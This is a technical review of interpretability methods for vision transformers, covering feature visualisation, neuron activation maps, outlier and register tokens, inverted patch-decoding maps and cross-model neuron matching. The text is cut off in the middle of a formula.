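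Both accounts predict the main result, so we need cases where they differ. One is DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer whose feed-forward pictures Ghiasi and colleagues present as further support for their method. Its tokens have 192 values, so its feed-forward layers have 768 neurons each, the same number said to be too few in ViT-B/16. If its pictures are about as legible as the feed-forward pictures from ViT-B/16, a width of 768 can't be the whole problem. That wouldn't settle the matter, since a smaller network may also have fewer features to store.

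The partial success in early layers fits both accounts too. Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that early layers have fewer features to store. But a token in the first block is still close to a linear function of its patch, and the image that maximises a linear function is that function's filter. Mixing a few smooth filters gives another smooth filter, which would look orderly whichever axes the network used.

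A more direct test would be to optimise images for random combinations of the feed-forward layer's 3,072 neurons. The width would be the same, so the pictures should change little if crowding is the cause, but get worse if the axes matter. In convolutional networks, *Feature Visualization* found that random directions were often interpretable, though less often than neurons. This suggests that losing the axes alone might not turn every picture into noise, and both causes may contribute.

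In *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) optimised images for single coordinates of the token vectors in ViT-B/16, using a different method and 1,000 steps. In layers 1 and 2 they found periodic dots, lines and stripes. The patterns became more structured in layers 3 and 4 and more complex in layer 5, where they see signs of objects and long-range relations. The patterns in the first layers may be regular simply because the patch embedding applies the same filters to every patch and the objective combines all the tokens. Repeating one high-scoring tile across all 196 patches is therefore close to the best solution, and it produces a pattern with a period of 16 pixels for almost any coordinate.

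### From texture to objects again

Images synthesised to excite feed-forward neurons in ViT-B/32 progress from simple to complex with depth, as they do in convolutional networks. Early layers produce edges and textures, middle layers produce more specific parts of images, and late layers produce whole objects. This order appears even though nothing in the architecture forces a transformer to begin with small patterns. Simple features may come first because complex ones take several nonlinear steps to compute, however much of the image the network can see.

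The evidence for this progression is visual. Ghiasi and colleagues did not score the complexity of the synthetic images or report how many neurons in each layer fit the pattern, but they paired each image with the photographs that most excite the same neuron. For one neuron in layer 5 of ViT-B/16, the synthetic image resembles gravel. The top photograph shows a lizard on a pebbly road, and the neuron is active at the gravel patches but not at the lizard. This supports the interpretation that the neuron responds to gravel, provided that activity at a patch token reflects that patch's content.

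They repeated the visualisations on 38 models, including DeiT, Swin, CoaT, ConViT, PiT and Twins. The sample is less varied than 38 separate designs would be, because ten of the models are versions of Swin and some of the others use ideas from convolutional networks. The survey also includes transformers trained with CLIP to match images with captions, and some of their neurons seem to respond to broader concepts.

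### Testing the use of backgrounds

Ghiasi and colleagues noticed that the synthetic images from transformers had better backgrounds than those from convolutional networks. One neuron in layer 6 seemed to respond to grass together with snow. In a photograph of a wolf, the neuron was active only in the background.

They tested this without synthetic images. ImageNet provides boxes around the objects in some of its photographs. They blanked out either the inside or the outside of the boxes and measured how often the correct class was still among the network's top five guesses. The figures are normalised top-5 accuracies.

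| Accuracy (%) | Background only | Object only | Full image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 28.10 | 93.91 | 98.44 |
| ViT-B/16 | 31.59 | 95.64 | 99.22 |
| ViT-L/16 | 33.69 | 96.18 | 99.57 |
| ResNet-50 | 18.69 | 89.69 | 98.00 |
| ResNet-152 | 19.68 | 90.74 | 98.85 |
| DenseNet-121 | 17.53 | 89.58 | 96.55 |

When shown only the background of an image, ViT-B/16 scores 31.59 percent and ResNet-50 scores 18.69 percent. Removing the background lowers ViT-B/16's score by less than four points and ResNet-50's by more than eight. Ghiasi and colleagues conclude that transformers use the background better than convolutional networks do and depend on it less.

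They discuss one confound, the boxes. A rectangle around a wolf includes some of the snow at its feet, so the object-only images also contain background, and a network that is good at using backgrounds could benefit from it. The background-only images are less affected, but the size and shape of the blank rectangle still give some information about the missing object.

The transformers' advantage may also come partly from being better classifiers. That can't be the whole explanation, because ResNet-152 is slightly more accurate than ViT-B/32 on full images but still more than eight points less accurate on backgrounds.

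Training data is a more serious problem. The 84.2 percent accuracy that Ghiasi and colleagues report for ViT-B/16 suggests that it was pretrained on one of the very large datasets that Dosovitskiy and colleagues used, while standard versions of the convolutional networks were trained only on ImageNet. The test photographs also came from ImageNet's training set, so every network had probably been trained on them, with their labels, and a larger network may have memorised more backgrounds. Finally, a photograph with a large blank rectangle is unlike anything in normal training, so a network that merely tolerates blank areas better would score higher on both tests. Attributing the gap to the architecture would require training both kinds of network on the same data and testing them on new photographs.

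### Fine detail and MACO

Many researchers treat the image as a sum of waves and optimise its Fourier coefficients instead of its pixels. Each wave has a magnitude, which sets how strong its stripes are, and a phase, which sets where they fall. An edge appears where many waves line up. *Feature Visualization* used this representation and amplified the low-frequency waves, which suppressed noise in images made from older networks.

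Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) showed in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that this no longer works in a vision transformer. They generated ten images for each of a ViT's 1,000 classes and averaged the magnitudes. The images had far more energy in fine detail than ImageNet photographs do. They did not see this in older networks such as VGG.

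This is compatible with another result from Ghiasi and colleagues. When they filtered fine detail out of photographs, the accuracy of ResNets dropped sharply, while transformers lost less accuracy. A network can react to fine detail without needing it, and activation maximisation finds any pattern that raises the neuron's value, whether or not the network relies on that pattern to classify photographs.

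The method of Fel and colleagues, called MACO, fixes each wave's magnitude at its average over natural images and optimises only the phases:

x = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ))

Here r contains the fixed magnitudes, φ contains the phases and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. MACO varies the phases because people recognise objects mainly from phase. With the magnitudes fixed, the optimiser can't add extra fine detail, and the method needs only two random alterations, cropping and weak noise.

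Fel and colleagues compared MACO with the older Fourier method on 500 class scores of a ViT. They measured the distance from each synthetic image to the nearest real images of its class in the ViT's intermediate layers. The distance was 1,097 for MACO and 1,817 for the Fourier method. FID, a standard measure of how much generated images differ from real ones, fell only from 258 with the Fourier method to 242 with MACO. FID uses a different network, Inception v3, so the improvement looks much smaller when measured outside the ViT.

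Fel and colleagues also tested the images on six other classifiers. These recognised the intended class in 48 to 84 percent of the MACO images made from the ViT, compared with 25 to 62 percent for the Fourier method. The range was 82 to 97 percent for MACO images made from a ResNet. MACO therefore helps with transformers, but on this measure it works better on a convolutional network. They also display MACO images for channels in four blocks of FlexiViT, a related transformer, but they scored only the images made for class outputs.

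Removing parts of MACO on FlexiViT produced images that excited the output more but were less realistic. The full method reached an average class score of 5.1. Removing the transparency mask, which hides unimportant regions, hardly changed the score. Removing the random cropping as well raised it to 8.2, and then removing the noise raised it to 11.7, while both measures of realism got worse. The full method still beat the Fourier method on both activation (5.1 against 3.2) and realism.

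Fixing the magnitudes also rules out some images. A picture made only of fine stripes has all its energy in a few waves, so MACO cannot produce it, even if an early neuron detects exactly that pattern. MACO can only make stripes in part of the picture or mix them with other structure. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a picture may have to depart from the statistics of natural images to reveal a spurious feature that a network relies on.

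Zhu and Cangelosi used the older Fourier method to compare classes across networks. Their images from ViT-B/16 showed recognisable ladybirds, monarch butterflies and pineapples, but the shapes were more diffuse than in three convolutional networks. They attribute the diffuseness to global attention, but this kind of method produces too much fine detail in transformers, so some of the difference may come from the optimisation rather than from what the transformer has learned.

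### VITAL

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) searches for an image that produces a similar spread of activations in the network's intermediate layers to a set of reference images, instead of maximising the neuron's activation. The references are random photographs of the class when the target is a class score, and the image patches that most excite the neuron when the target is an inner neuron.

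VITAL compares the activations by rank. Suppose a channel has the values 4, 1 and 2 at three positions in the synthetic image and 5, 9 and 7 in the reference. VITAL matches the largest value with the largest, the second largest with the second largest, and the smallest with the smallest, so the targets for the three positions are 9, 5 and 7. The loss is the mean squared difference, (25 + 16 + 25)/3 = 22, and the optimiser changes the image to reduce it. A photograph of a dog has only a few positions where an eye detector is strongly active, so an image covered in eyes would match it badly. The comparison ignores where the activations occur, which may be one reason VITAL has trouble with complex spatial arrangements.

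Görgün and colleagues tested it on two large vision transformers. The table shows how often the visualised network, and separately CLIP, assigned the synthetic images to the intended class. CLIP was not used to make the images.

| Correct class (%) | ViT-L/16 itself | CLIP, on ViT-L/16 images | ViT-L/32 itself | CLIP, on ViT-L/32 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | 99.8 | 68.2 | 89.6 | 56.0 |
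| MACO | 44.3 | 3.9 | 24.9 | 17.5 |
| Fourier method | 25.3 | 1.7 | 17.0 | 10.3 |
| Real photographs | – | 64.8 | – | 65.8 |

VITAL's images are far easier to recognise. MACO does much worse here than in the tests by Fel and colleagues, who used different transformers and larger images, so the set-up may partly explain its low scores.

The comparison is also uneven because VITAL is given photographs of what its images are meant to show. In its basic form, the loss doesn't include the target neuron, which affects the result only through the choice of reference photographs. If someone supplied photographs of cats for a neuron that doesn't respond to cats, the optimiser would still produce something like a cat. CLIP recognises VITAL's images for ViT-L/16 slightly more easily than real photographs. This shows that the images summarise a class well, but not that ViT-L/16 relies on everything in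 them.

Görgün and colleagues recognise this problem for inner neurons. A neuron that detects beaks may have grass in most of its reference patches, and plain matching would reproduce the grass. They therefore multiply each activation by its relevance to the target neuron, which they compute with layer-wise relevance propagation. This removes features that don't influence the neuron, but the result also depends on the relevance method. They list AttnLRP, the version for transformers, as a future addition. The scores in the table are for class outputs.

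### Every method has a prior

Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why none of these methods can avoid assumptions about images. Let s(x) be a neuron's activation and R(x) a penalty, such as total variation. The image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) also maximises

exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x))

The second factor has the form of a probability distribution over images, called a prior. With total variation, the prior gives smooth images a higher probability than rough ones. MACO's prior allows only images with average magnitudes, and VITAL's comes from the reference photographs. A smooth picture may therefore be smooth because of the neuron or because of the penalty, and we can't tell which from the picture alone.

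Choosing only the highest-scoring image is also a problem because that image can be unlike almost all the others that excite the neuron. Similarly, if every pixel value is drawn independently from a normal distribution around grey, the most probable image is uniformly grey, although a random draw would practically never look like that.

Zhou and colleagues therefore look for a whole distribution of images q. It should stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images p while reaching a chosen average activation. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(q/p) over images drawn from q. The solution is

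q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(β·s(x))

where a larger β gives a higher average activation. For example, suppose that 90 percent of images give an activation of 0, 9 percent give 2 and 1 percent give 5. With β = 1, the shares become about 30, 22 and 49 percent, and the average activation is 2.9. Activation maximisation would show only the last group.

A diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many small steps, draws images from q, with each step nudged towards higher activation. For one feature related to tennis, weakly activating images showed green courts and white lines, while strongly activating ones showed a ball, so an image of the maximum alone would have missed the court.

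The test network was a convolutional version of DINOv3, and the features were learned directions, so these results are not direct evidence about neurons in a transformer. Across 100 features at similar activation levels, the images scored 0.58 on QualiCLIP, an automatic measure of image quality, compared with 0.42 for MACO. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the diffusion model with one trained only on faces, the score fell to 0.48, still higher than MACO's, although faces are an unsuitable prior for features in general. Image quality is evidently a poor guide to how well a picture represents a feature.

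Another of their experiments shows how much a prior can change the image. They generated images with a second goal, similarity to a caption describing a great white shark. Over four images, the similarity score rose from 4 to 41 and the content changed markedly, but the feature's activation stayed between 16 and 18. Very different pictures can thus excite the same feature about equally. A high activation confirms that something in the picture excites the feature, but not that the most eye-catching object does.

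With a weak prior, the synthetic images excite the neuron but mean little to a person. Strengthening the prior makes them clearer, but their content may then come from the prior. Zhou and colleagues accept that their natural-image prior can hide unnatural patterns that the network relies on. One check is to visualise the same neuron under several priors and trust only what appears under all of them. Another is to remove the supposed feature from the image and measure whether the neuron's activation falls.

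### Whether synthetic images take the same path

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether a network processes synthetic images the same way as photographs. They argue that if a synthetic image explains how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units on the way to the cat output as photographs of cats do.

In each layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations for a synthetic image and those for photographs of the same class. Two other correlations set the scale:

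score = (synthetic − different) / (same − different)

"Same" is the correlation between two photographs of the same class, and "different" is that between photographs of two different classes. If these are 0.5 and 0.3, for instance, and the synthetic image correlates at 0.32, its score is 0.1. A score of 1 means that the network processes the synthetic image like a typical photograph of its class, and 0 means that it processes the image like a photograph of another class.

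When Geirhos and colleagues tested class outputs of InceptionV1 with images made by the method from *Feature Visualization*, the similarity score stayed near zero through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third. Other measures of similarity gave the same result. They conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Photographs of one class share backgrounds, lighting and typical compositions, which raise the "same" correlation without necessarily contributing to the class score. A synthetic image that contained only the decisive features would have a lower correlation because it left these out. Geirhos and colleagues allow for differences in the earliest layers. Their stronger point is that synthetic images also differ from real ones in the middle layers, which are supposed to detect textures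 and object parts. A synthetic cat with recognisable fur and eyes should resemble a real cat there, but by this measure it does not.

The test doesn't depend on convolution, so anyone could apply it to the feed-forward neurons of ViT-B/16. The closest existing result is from Fel and colleagues, who found that MACO's images were closer to real images in a ViT's intermediate layers than the Fourier method's were. VITAL would probably do well too, but a good score would mean less because VITAL optimises something close to what the test measures. Geirhos and colleagues say that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient.

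### What a maximum can tell us

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what one could learn from a perfect visualisation. They asked whether knowing the image that excites a neuron most, the image that excites it least, and both activations would let us predict the neuron's activation for a new image.

If we know a function's maximum and minimum, guessing the midpoint for any image is never wrong by more than half the range. Provably, no rule can guarantee a smaller error if all we else know is that the function is a neural network. For any network and any rule, there is another network with the same maximum and minimum for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some image. No rule can even guarantee a correct prediction of whether a new image's value is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

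Stronger assumptions about a neuron do little to help predict its output from its visualisations. For example, suppose two neurons take the same two pixels, a and b, as input, each with a value between 0 and 1. One computes 0.9a + 0.1b and the other 0.1a + 0.9b. Both outputs are lowest when the pixels are (0, 0) and highest when they are (1, 1), so the neurons' visualisations are identical. But for the pixels (1, 0), the first neuron outputs 0.9 and the second 0.1. In the full analysis, exact prediction was possible only for constant functions and for linear functions of a single input.

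These results apply to transformers as much as to convolutional networks, because the proofs don't depend on the architecture. But they are worst-case results, so they show that an interpretation of a synthetic image isn't guaranteed to be correct, without showing how often such interpretations are wrong for trained neurons. Someone who controls a network can also make its visualisations misleading while barely changing its behaviour on photographs, so an outside auditor shouldn't rely on visualisations alone.

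Researchers can also measure a neuron's responses between the minimum and the maximum. Cammarata and colleagues did this for the curve detector, using drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Researchers could do the same for the gravel neuron in ViT-B/16, using photographs of sand, pebbles, bricks and rubble chosen before anyone looks at its activations.

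## Whether activity at a patch is about that patch

A heat map lays a neuron's 196 patch values over the photograph. For the gravel neuron, the map was bright at the pebbles and dark at the lizard. This suggests that the neuron responds to pebbles wherever they lie, assuming that each token still describes its own patch.

The small windows of a convolutional network's lower layers guarantee something similar, but a transformer has no such guarantee. The neuron's value at patch p is

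GELU(w · LN(zₚ) + b)

where w and b are the neuron's weights and bias, and zₚ is the token's running sum, to which attention can add information from other patches. Whether zₚ remains mostly about patch p depends on what the network has learned.

### How much of the location survives

Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared tokens with the pixels they started from. They took the token at one position in the final block and calculated how similar it was between the two images in each pair, using a sample of about 10,000 images. They did the same for the raw pixels at each position, then compared the token's table of similarities with each pixel table using centred kernel alignment (CKA), the cosine of the angle between two tables after centring.

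Tokens from the interior of the image matched their own patch best, while tokens from the edge also matched other edge patches. The top layer of a ResNet was much less localised.

Skip connections help to explain why a patch token still reflects its own patch. In the second half of ViT-B/16, most of each patch token comes through the skip connections, and the attention and feed-forward steps add relatively little. Raghu and colleagues also used gradients to measure which pixels affect the central token. About halfway through the network, the token came to depend on the whole image, but its own patch still stood out. The patch stood out far less when they measured the attention output before the skip connection was added.

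How closely a token's activity reflects its own patch also depends on how the network produces its class scores. When Raghu and colleagues trained a transformer to classify from the average of its patch tokens instead of from a class token, the tokens were much less localised. Classifying from the average trains every token to carry information about the class.

CKA compares whole tokens, so it can't show whether single neurons preserve spatial information. For each neuron, Ghiasi and colleagues took the photographs that activated it most and counted a patch as active if the neuron's value there was above 0.5. They blacked out all the inactive patches, then a growing share of the active ones, and measured how much activity was left. If each patch's activity depends on its own content, removing half of the active patches should remove about half of the activity. They found this linear relation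 in every layer except the last.

Of the two quantities plotted, the number of active patches is better evidence that activity at a patch is about that patch than the sum of their activity. If every token's activity instead reflected the average amount of gravel in the image, the sum would also fall in a straight line, but the number of active patches would stay constant until the activity of all of them dropped below 0.5 at the same time.

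A token's information about its own patch can also come from other patches. In *From Edges to Depth*, Sanghavi (2026) trained linear models to predict the distance to the surface in a patch from that patch's token alone in ViT-B/16. The average error was about 88 centimetres in layers 5 and 8, compared with about 112 in a randomly initialised network. The distance to a plain wall can't be determined from one patch of it, so the network must infer it from the surroundings. A heat map of a neuron for distant surfaces would therefore mark those surfaces, but not the pixels that caused the activity.

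### The last block

Ghiasi and colleagues found that neurons' activity maps lose most of their detail in the last block of ViT-B/16. One neuron responds to shopping carts, for example, but its activity is nearly uniform across the photograph. They suggest that this block works like average pooling and spreads information about the whole image to every token.

They tested this idea in two ways. In the first test, patch tokens attended only to one another in blocks 1 to 11, and the class token then entered block 12 with the same value for every image. In the second, they left the network intact but applied its classification head to one patch token at a time, without any retraining.

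| ImageNet accuracy of ViT-B/16 (%) | Top 1 | Top 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal network | 84.20 | 97.16 |
| Class token isolated until the last block | 78.61 | 94.18 |
| Head reads one patch token, average over positions | 75.75 | 90.99 |
| Head reads one patch token, best position | 80.16 | 95.65 |

A single block can therefore give the class token most of the information needed to classify the image. The patch tokens collect much of the same information, probably because attention applies the same learned weights to every token. Training also does not keep them local at this point, since the class score no longer depends on them.

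Ghiasi and colleagues say these results contradict Raghu and colleagues, who found that patch tokens stay localised through to the last layer and that single patch tokens classify poorly unless the network was trained with averaging. But the experiments differ. Raghu and colleagues mostly used networks trained on JFT-300M, which has about 300 million images. For the classification test, they used ViT-B/32 and trained a new linear classifier on only ten images per class. Ghiasi and colleagues used ViT-B/16 with its existing ImageNet head.

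Both results could also hold for the same network. Suppose 90 percent of the variation in a token describes its patch and 10 percent describes the class. CKA would match the token to its patch, and a new classifier trained on ten examples per class might not learn to detect the part about the class. The existing head already uses that part and could still classify the image. Running both tests on one network would show whether this explains the disagreement.

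The accuracy figures from Ghiasi and colleagues show that each token gains information about the class, but not that all tokens end up with roughly identical information, as they claim. Sanghavi tested what the tokens lose. A linear model that detects whether an object boundary crosses a patch reached an average precision of 0.833 in layer 5 but only 0.617 in layer 12, close to the random network's 0.593. The advantage over the random network in predicting depth shrank from about 25 centimetres in layer 8 to about 10 in layer 12. Much of the local information is therefore lost or becomes harder to read, but some remains.

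Maps of the last block's 3,072 neurons therefore need separate treatment. These neurons come after that block's attention step, so a uniform map doesn't show that a neuron responds to something spread across the whole image.

### Background patches that store other information

Some tokens lose their location well before the last block. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) found such tokens in DINOv2, the successor to DINO. Most of DINOv2's patch tokens have a length (the square root of the sum of their squared values) between 0 and 100 at the output, but in the largest version, 2.37 percent are longer than 150. These *outlier tokens* mostly come from patches that closely resemble their neighbours, such as patches of plain background.

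To find out what outlier tokens contain, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens:

| Linear model on one token | Ordinary tokens | Outlier tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the image predicted correctly (%) | 41.7 | 22.8 |
| Error in reconstructing the patch's pixels | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet accuracy (%) | 65.8 | 69.0 |
| Accuracy on types of aircraft (%) | 17.1 | 79.1 |
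| Accuracy on types of car (%) | 10.8 | 85.2 |

Outlier tokens contain less information about their own patch than ordinary tokens do and much more about the whole image, though the difference on ImageNet is small. Darcet and colleagues conclude that the network learns to reuse the tokens of redundant patches as storage. For example, overwriting one of many similar patches of sky loses little information.

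In DINOv2, the outliers appeared around layer 15 of 40, only after a third of training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. But DeiT-III and OpenCLIP have them even at Base size, while the original DINO doesn't have them. Darcet and colleagues could not fully determine why.

These tokens produce bright background spots in attention maps. Their effect on neuron maps is less direct. Layer normalisation removes the difference in length before the feed-forward step, so an outlier token doesn't excite every neuron ten times as strongly. But its content is still unusual, so a neuron active at a patch of sky may be responding to information about a car elsewhere in the photograph.

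One remedy is to give the network somewhere else to store this information. Darcet and colleagues added extra learned tokens, called *registers*, to the input and discarded them at the output. After training with registers, the outliers disappeared from the patch tokens of DINOv2, DeiT-III and OpenCLIP. A single register was enough to remove the visible spots in a large DINOv2 model. ImageNet accuracy hardly changed. The registers also affected LOST, a method that finds objects without labels. On one set of photographs, its score rose from 35.3 to 55.4 with DINOv2 but fell slightly with OpenCLIP, from 38.8 to 37.1, so removing the outliers doesn't always make objects easier to find.

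Adding registers requires retraining the network. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) describes an alternative for already trained networks, which is to identify the neurons that create the outliers and edit their activations. A heat map of one of these neurons would probably show bright spots on plain background, and someone could easily mislabel it a sky detector, although its main effect is to turn certain tokens into storage.

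It is therefore worth plotting token lengths before trusting a neuron map. Darcet and colleagues chose their cut-off of 150 because the lengths in DINOv2 formed two separate groups. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the longest 2 percent of tokens as outliers. This rule is easier to apply to different networks, but it labels some tokens as outliers even where no separate group exists.

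### Reading a class from each patch

Another popular heat map, *patch decoding*, uses the classification head, as the single-patch test above does. It applies the head to every patch token in a layer and shows the score for one class at each position. In a photograph of an elephant, we would expect the elephant's patches to score highest for "elephant".

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested this expectation on dozens of networks. They used photographs with outlined objects and took the score of the correct class at each patch. For networks like CLIP, which have no classification head, they used the similarity between the patch token and the text "a photo of a" followed by the class name. They then averaged the scores over the object's patches and over the background:

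S_obj = average score of the object's patches

S_bg = average score of all other patches

A = share of images in which S_obj > S_bg

They call a network *aligned* if A is at least 66.7 percent, *inverted* if it is below 33.3 percent, and *unexplainable* in between. They mostly decoded the second-to-last layer, because its patch tokens still affect the class score through the last block's attention.

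| Network | A, second-to-last layer (%) | A, last layer (%) | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4 | 93.8 | 91.2 |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2 | 95.1 | 95.6 |
| ViT-B/16 trained with SAM | 6.4 | 11.2 | 92.4 |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 90.6 |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0 | 14.3 | – |

SAM is a training method that favours weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. DeiT-B and DeiT-S differ mainly in size, yet their maps are nearly always opposite. In DeiT-S, the background scores higher than the foreground for the correct class in almost every photograph, although the network classifies about 90% of them correctly.

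The last-layer figure for ViT-B/16 is also relevant to the disagreement about its last block. Objects still score higher than the background in 93.8 percent of images, so the patch tokens can't all be identical. But the differences could be small, because A measures only whether the object or the background scores higher.

Every CLIP-style network that Schaffer and colleagues tested was inverted, including one they trained with a different loss that scores each image-caption pair separately. Longer tokens don't explain the inverted classifiers, because A for DeiT-S was still 1.3 percent after correction for length. Registers had no consistent effect. They raised A from 75.6 to 96.8 percent in the largest DINOv2 model but lowered it from 63.5 to 41.1 percent in the next largest.

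"Unexplainable" is a misleading name for some of the networks in the middle range. The value of A can be close to 50 percent because object and background score about the same, or because the map is aligned for some classes and inverted for others. In the large DINOv2 model without registers, the last layer was aligned for objects other than animals but not for animals, which the overall figure of 63.5 percent does not show.

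### Opposite maps from the same training

Schaffer and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial images to find out what determines whether maps are aligned or inverted. Each image was 20 by 20 pixels of random noise with an 8 by 8 object at a random position. They changed how strongly the object's pixels varied compared with the background's, and trained three networks for each setting.

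Classifiers tended to be aligned when the background varied more and inverted when the object varied more. Networks trained like CLIP, to match images with a second set of data, tended to be aligned when object and background varied about equally and inverted when either varied much more than the other. But in one setting, the three networks differed only in their random seed, and one was aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable.

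Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a transformer can classify as well as possible with any of the three kinds of map. In their toy problem, an image is a row of N numbers, one of which is the object. For a given class, each patch token contains a positive number eₙ, which measures how much better that class explains the patch than background does. The best possible classifier sums these numbers to get v, takes the logarithm of v and adds a constant for the class.

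The toy transformer has one attention step, in which every token attends equally to all tokens, and a skip connection. Its values are scaled so that attention adds αv to every token, where α is a number we can choose. The class token starts at zero and ends at αv, while patch n ends at eₙ + αv. The head divides by α before it takes the logarithm:

class token: αv / α = v

patch n: (eₙ + αv) / α = v + eₙ/α

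The class score therefore doesn't depend on α, but the patch scores do. Suppose that the object has e = 6 and two background patches have e = 1 each, so v = 8. The head then takes the logarithm of these numbers:

| α | Class token | Object patch | Each background patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 9 |
| −1 | 8 | 2 | 7 |
| 100 | 8 | 8.06 | 8.01 |

With α = 1 the map is aligned, with α = −1 it is inverted, and with α = 100 it is nearly flat. All three networks give the same class scores for every image, so their training loss is the same. In the full proof, the object scores higher on average for any positive α and lower on average for any α of −1 or below. These results are averages because background noise in a single image can happen to resemble the object.

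The proof shows that inverted maps are compatible with perfect classification, but it doesn't explain why DeiT-S has them. In the toy model, the loss never depends on the final patch tokens, whereas in a real network it does depend on the patch tokens in the second-to-last layer. But those tokens reach the class token only through the last block's attention, whose matrices can reverse a sign. The head never reads them directly during training, so they don't have to match it.

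### What inverted maps imply for neurons

Schaffer and colleagues didn't test neuron activation maps, and the inversion doesn't necessarily occur in them. Patch decoding applies the head to tokens it wasn't trained on, whereas a neuron map shows values that the network itself computes at each patch and uses in later steps.

In the toy model, before the head divides by α, the object and background patches have the values 14 and 9 if α = 1, and −2 and −7 if α = −1. The object's value is 5 higher in both networks, so a heat map of these values would mark the object correctly in both. The inversion happens only when the head divides by −1.

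However, a correct heat map doesn't show how the neuron affects the classification. To measure that, it would be safer to switch the neuron off and record the change in the class score than to multiply its output weights by those of the head. The multiplication relies on the same assumption as patch decoding, and in an inverted network such as DeiT-S, it could make a neuron appear to count against a class that it supports.

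The single-patch test by Ghiasi and colleagues depends on the head in the same way. It gave a clear result for ViT-B/16, whose patch scores are aligned. Low accuracy on the same test in an inverted network would not show that the tokens had stayed local, because they might hold the class information in a form that the head decodes incorrectly.

We can test a single neuron's map without using the head. For the gravel neuron, we could replace the pixels of a bright patch with grass and keep the rest of the photograph, then restore the gravel and replace everything else. If the neuron's activity at that patch disappears in the first case and remains in the second, the activity depends on the gravel in that patch.

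## Matching neurons across architectures, and the concept neurons of CLIP

Synthetic images from a transformer progress from edges to textures to objects, much like those from a convolutional network. But two neurons can have similar synthetic images and still respond to different photographs. A more direct way to compare the networks is to run both on the same images and look for pairs of neurons that are active in the same places.

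### Rosetta Neurons

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023), by Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues, makes this comparison across eight models. Three are versions of the convolutional ResNet-50, one trained with ImageNet labels, one with DINO and one with CLIP. Two are vision transformers, one trained with DINO and the other as a masked autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden patches of an image. The remaining three, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, are generators, which turn random numbers into images and are built mainly from convolutions.

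The procedure pairs a generator with one of the other networks:

1. Generate 1,600 images and record the activity of all the generator's channels along the way.
2. Run the same images through the other network and record every neuron after its ReLU or GELU.
3. For each possible pair of a channel and a neuron, enlarge the smaller activity map to the size of the larger one and correlate the two over all images and positions.
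4. Keep a pair only if each member is among the other's five best matches.

If u and v are the two activities at the same position in the same image, the correlation is the average of

(u − ū)(v − v̄) / (σᵤσᵥ)

where ū and v̄ are the means and σᵤ and σᵥ the standard deviations. The scale of the activities therefore doesn't matter. A neuron with the values 0, 1, 0 and 3 at four positions correlates perfectly with one that has 5, 7, 5 and 11.

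Step 4 removes one-sided matches. A face neuron in one network may correlate best with a neuron for bright objects in the other because the other network has no face neuron. The neuron for bright objects will usually have at least five better matches, so the step removes the pair. However, the rule sets no minimum correlation, so two weakly correlated neurons can still pass.

To find features that several networks share, the group kept the generator channels that had a match in every network, then merged channels that matched one another. This typically left about 50 concepts per set of images. For images of tench, a fish that often appears in an angler's hands, the concepts included the person's head, hand and shirt, the fish, contours, shading and skin tone.

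The generator can also show what a pair responds to. The group adjusted the generator's random input until the channel's map matched its partner's, and repeated this from several starting points. One neuron was active on a hat, but the generated images had the colour red in common, not hats.

DINO and MAE use no labels, so a feature they share with an ImageNet classifier can't come from the labels alone. This extends to transformers the universality claim of Olah and colleagues, who had compared only convolutional networks.

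### What matching leaves out

Fifty concepts are few compared with the 36,864 feed-forward neurons of a Base-size transformer. A neuron without a match may respond to something that only transformers detect, but it may also mix several features, or respond to something that the generated images didn't contain. Because every comparison goes through a generator, a feature that two transformers share but the generator lacks would not be found. *Rosetta Neurons* doesn't report whether a transformer and a ResNet have fewer matches than two ResNets do, and we would need that comparison to measure the effect of the architecture.

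Correlation can also pair neurons that respond to different things. In one photograph of a dog, a channel of StyleGAN-XL and a neuron of the DINO ResNet were both active where the tongue would normally be, although the dog's mouth hid it. Both may have been responding to the surroundings in which tongues usually appear. Olah and colleagues had warned about the same problem with fur and dogs' bodies.

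Even a correct match can hide a difference between the architectures. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) examines directions that sparse autoencoders found in three vision transformers, and reports that transformers learn edges, curves and low-frequency textures, as convolutional networks do. One direction in the first layer responds to L-shaped corners that line up with the patch grid, but not to the same corners split across several patches. A convolutional filter that moves two pixels at a time would find the corner almost anywhere. The two detectors would still respond to many of the same corners, so matching could pair them, and anyone who saw only their pictures would give them the same name.

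### Shared neurons in larger transformers

The 2023 group couldn't find matches in diffusion models. They suspected that each step of such a model depends more on the noisy image it receives than on any particular neuron. A follow-up, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026), used one-step diffusion transformers. It matched their neurons with those of vision transformers from the OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio families, the last of which learns by reconstructing masked images. The matching used 50,000 images and kept only pairs in which each neuron was the other's best match.

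The number of shared neurons R grew with the number of neurons x in the networks as

R = c·x^α

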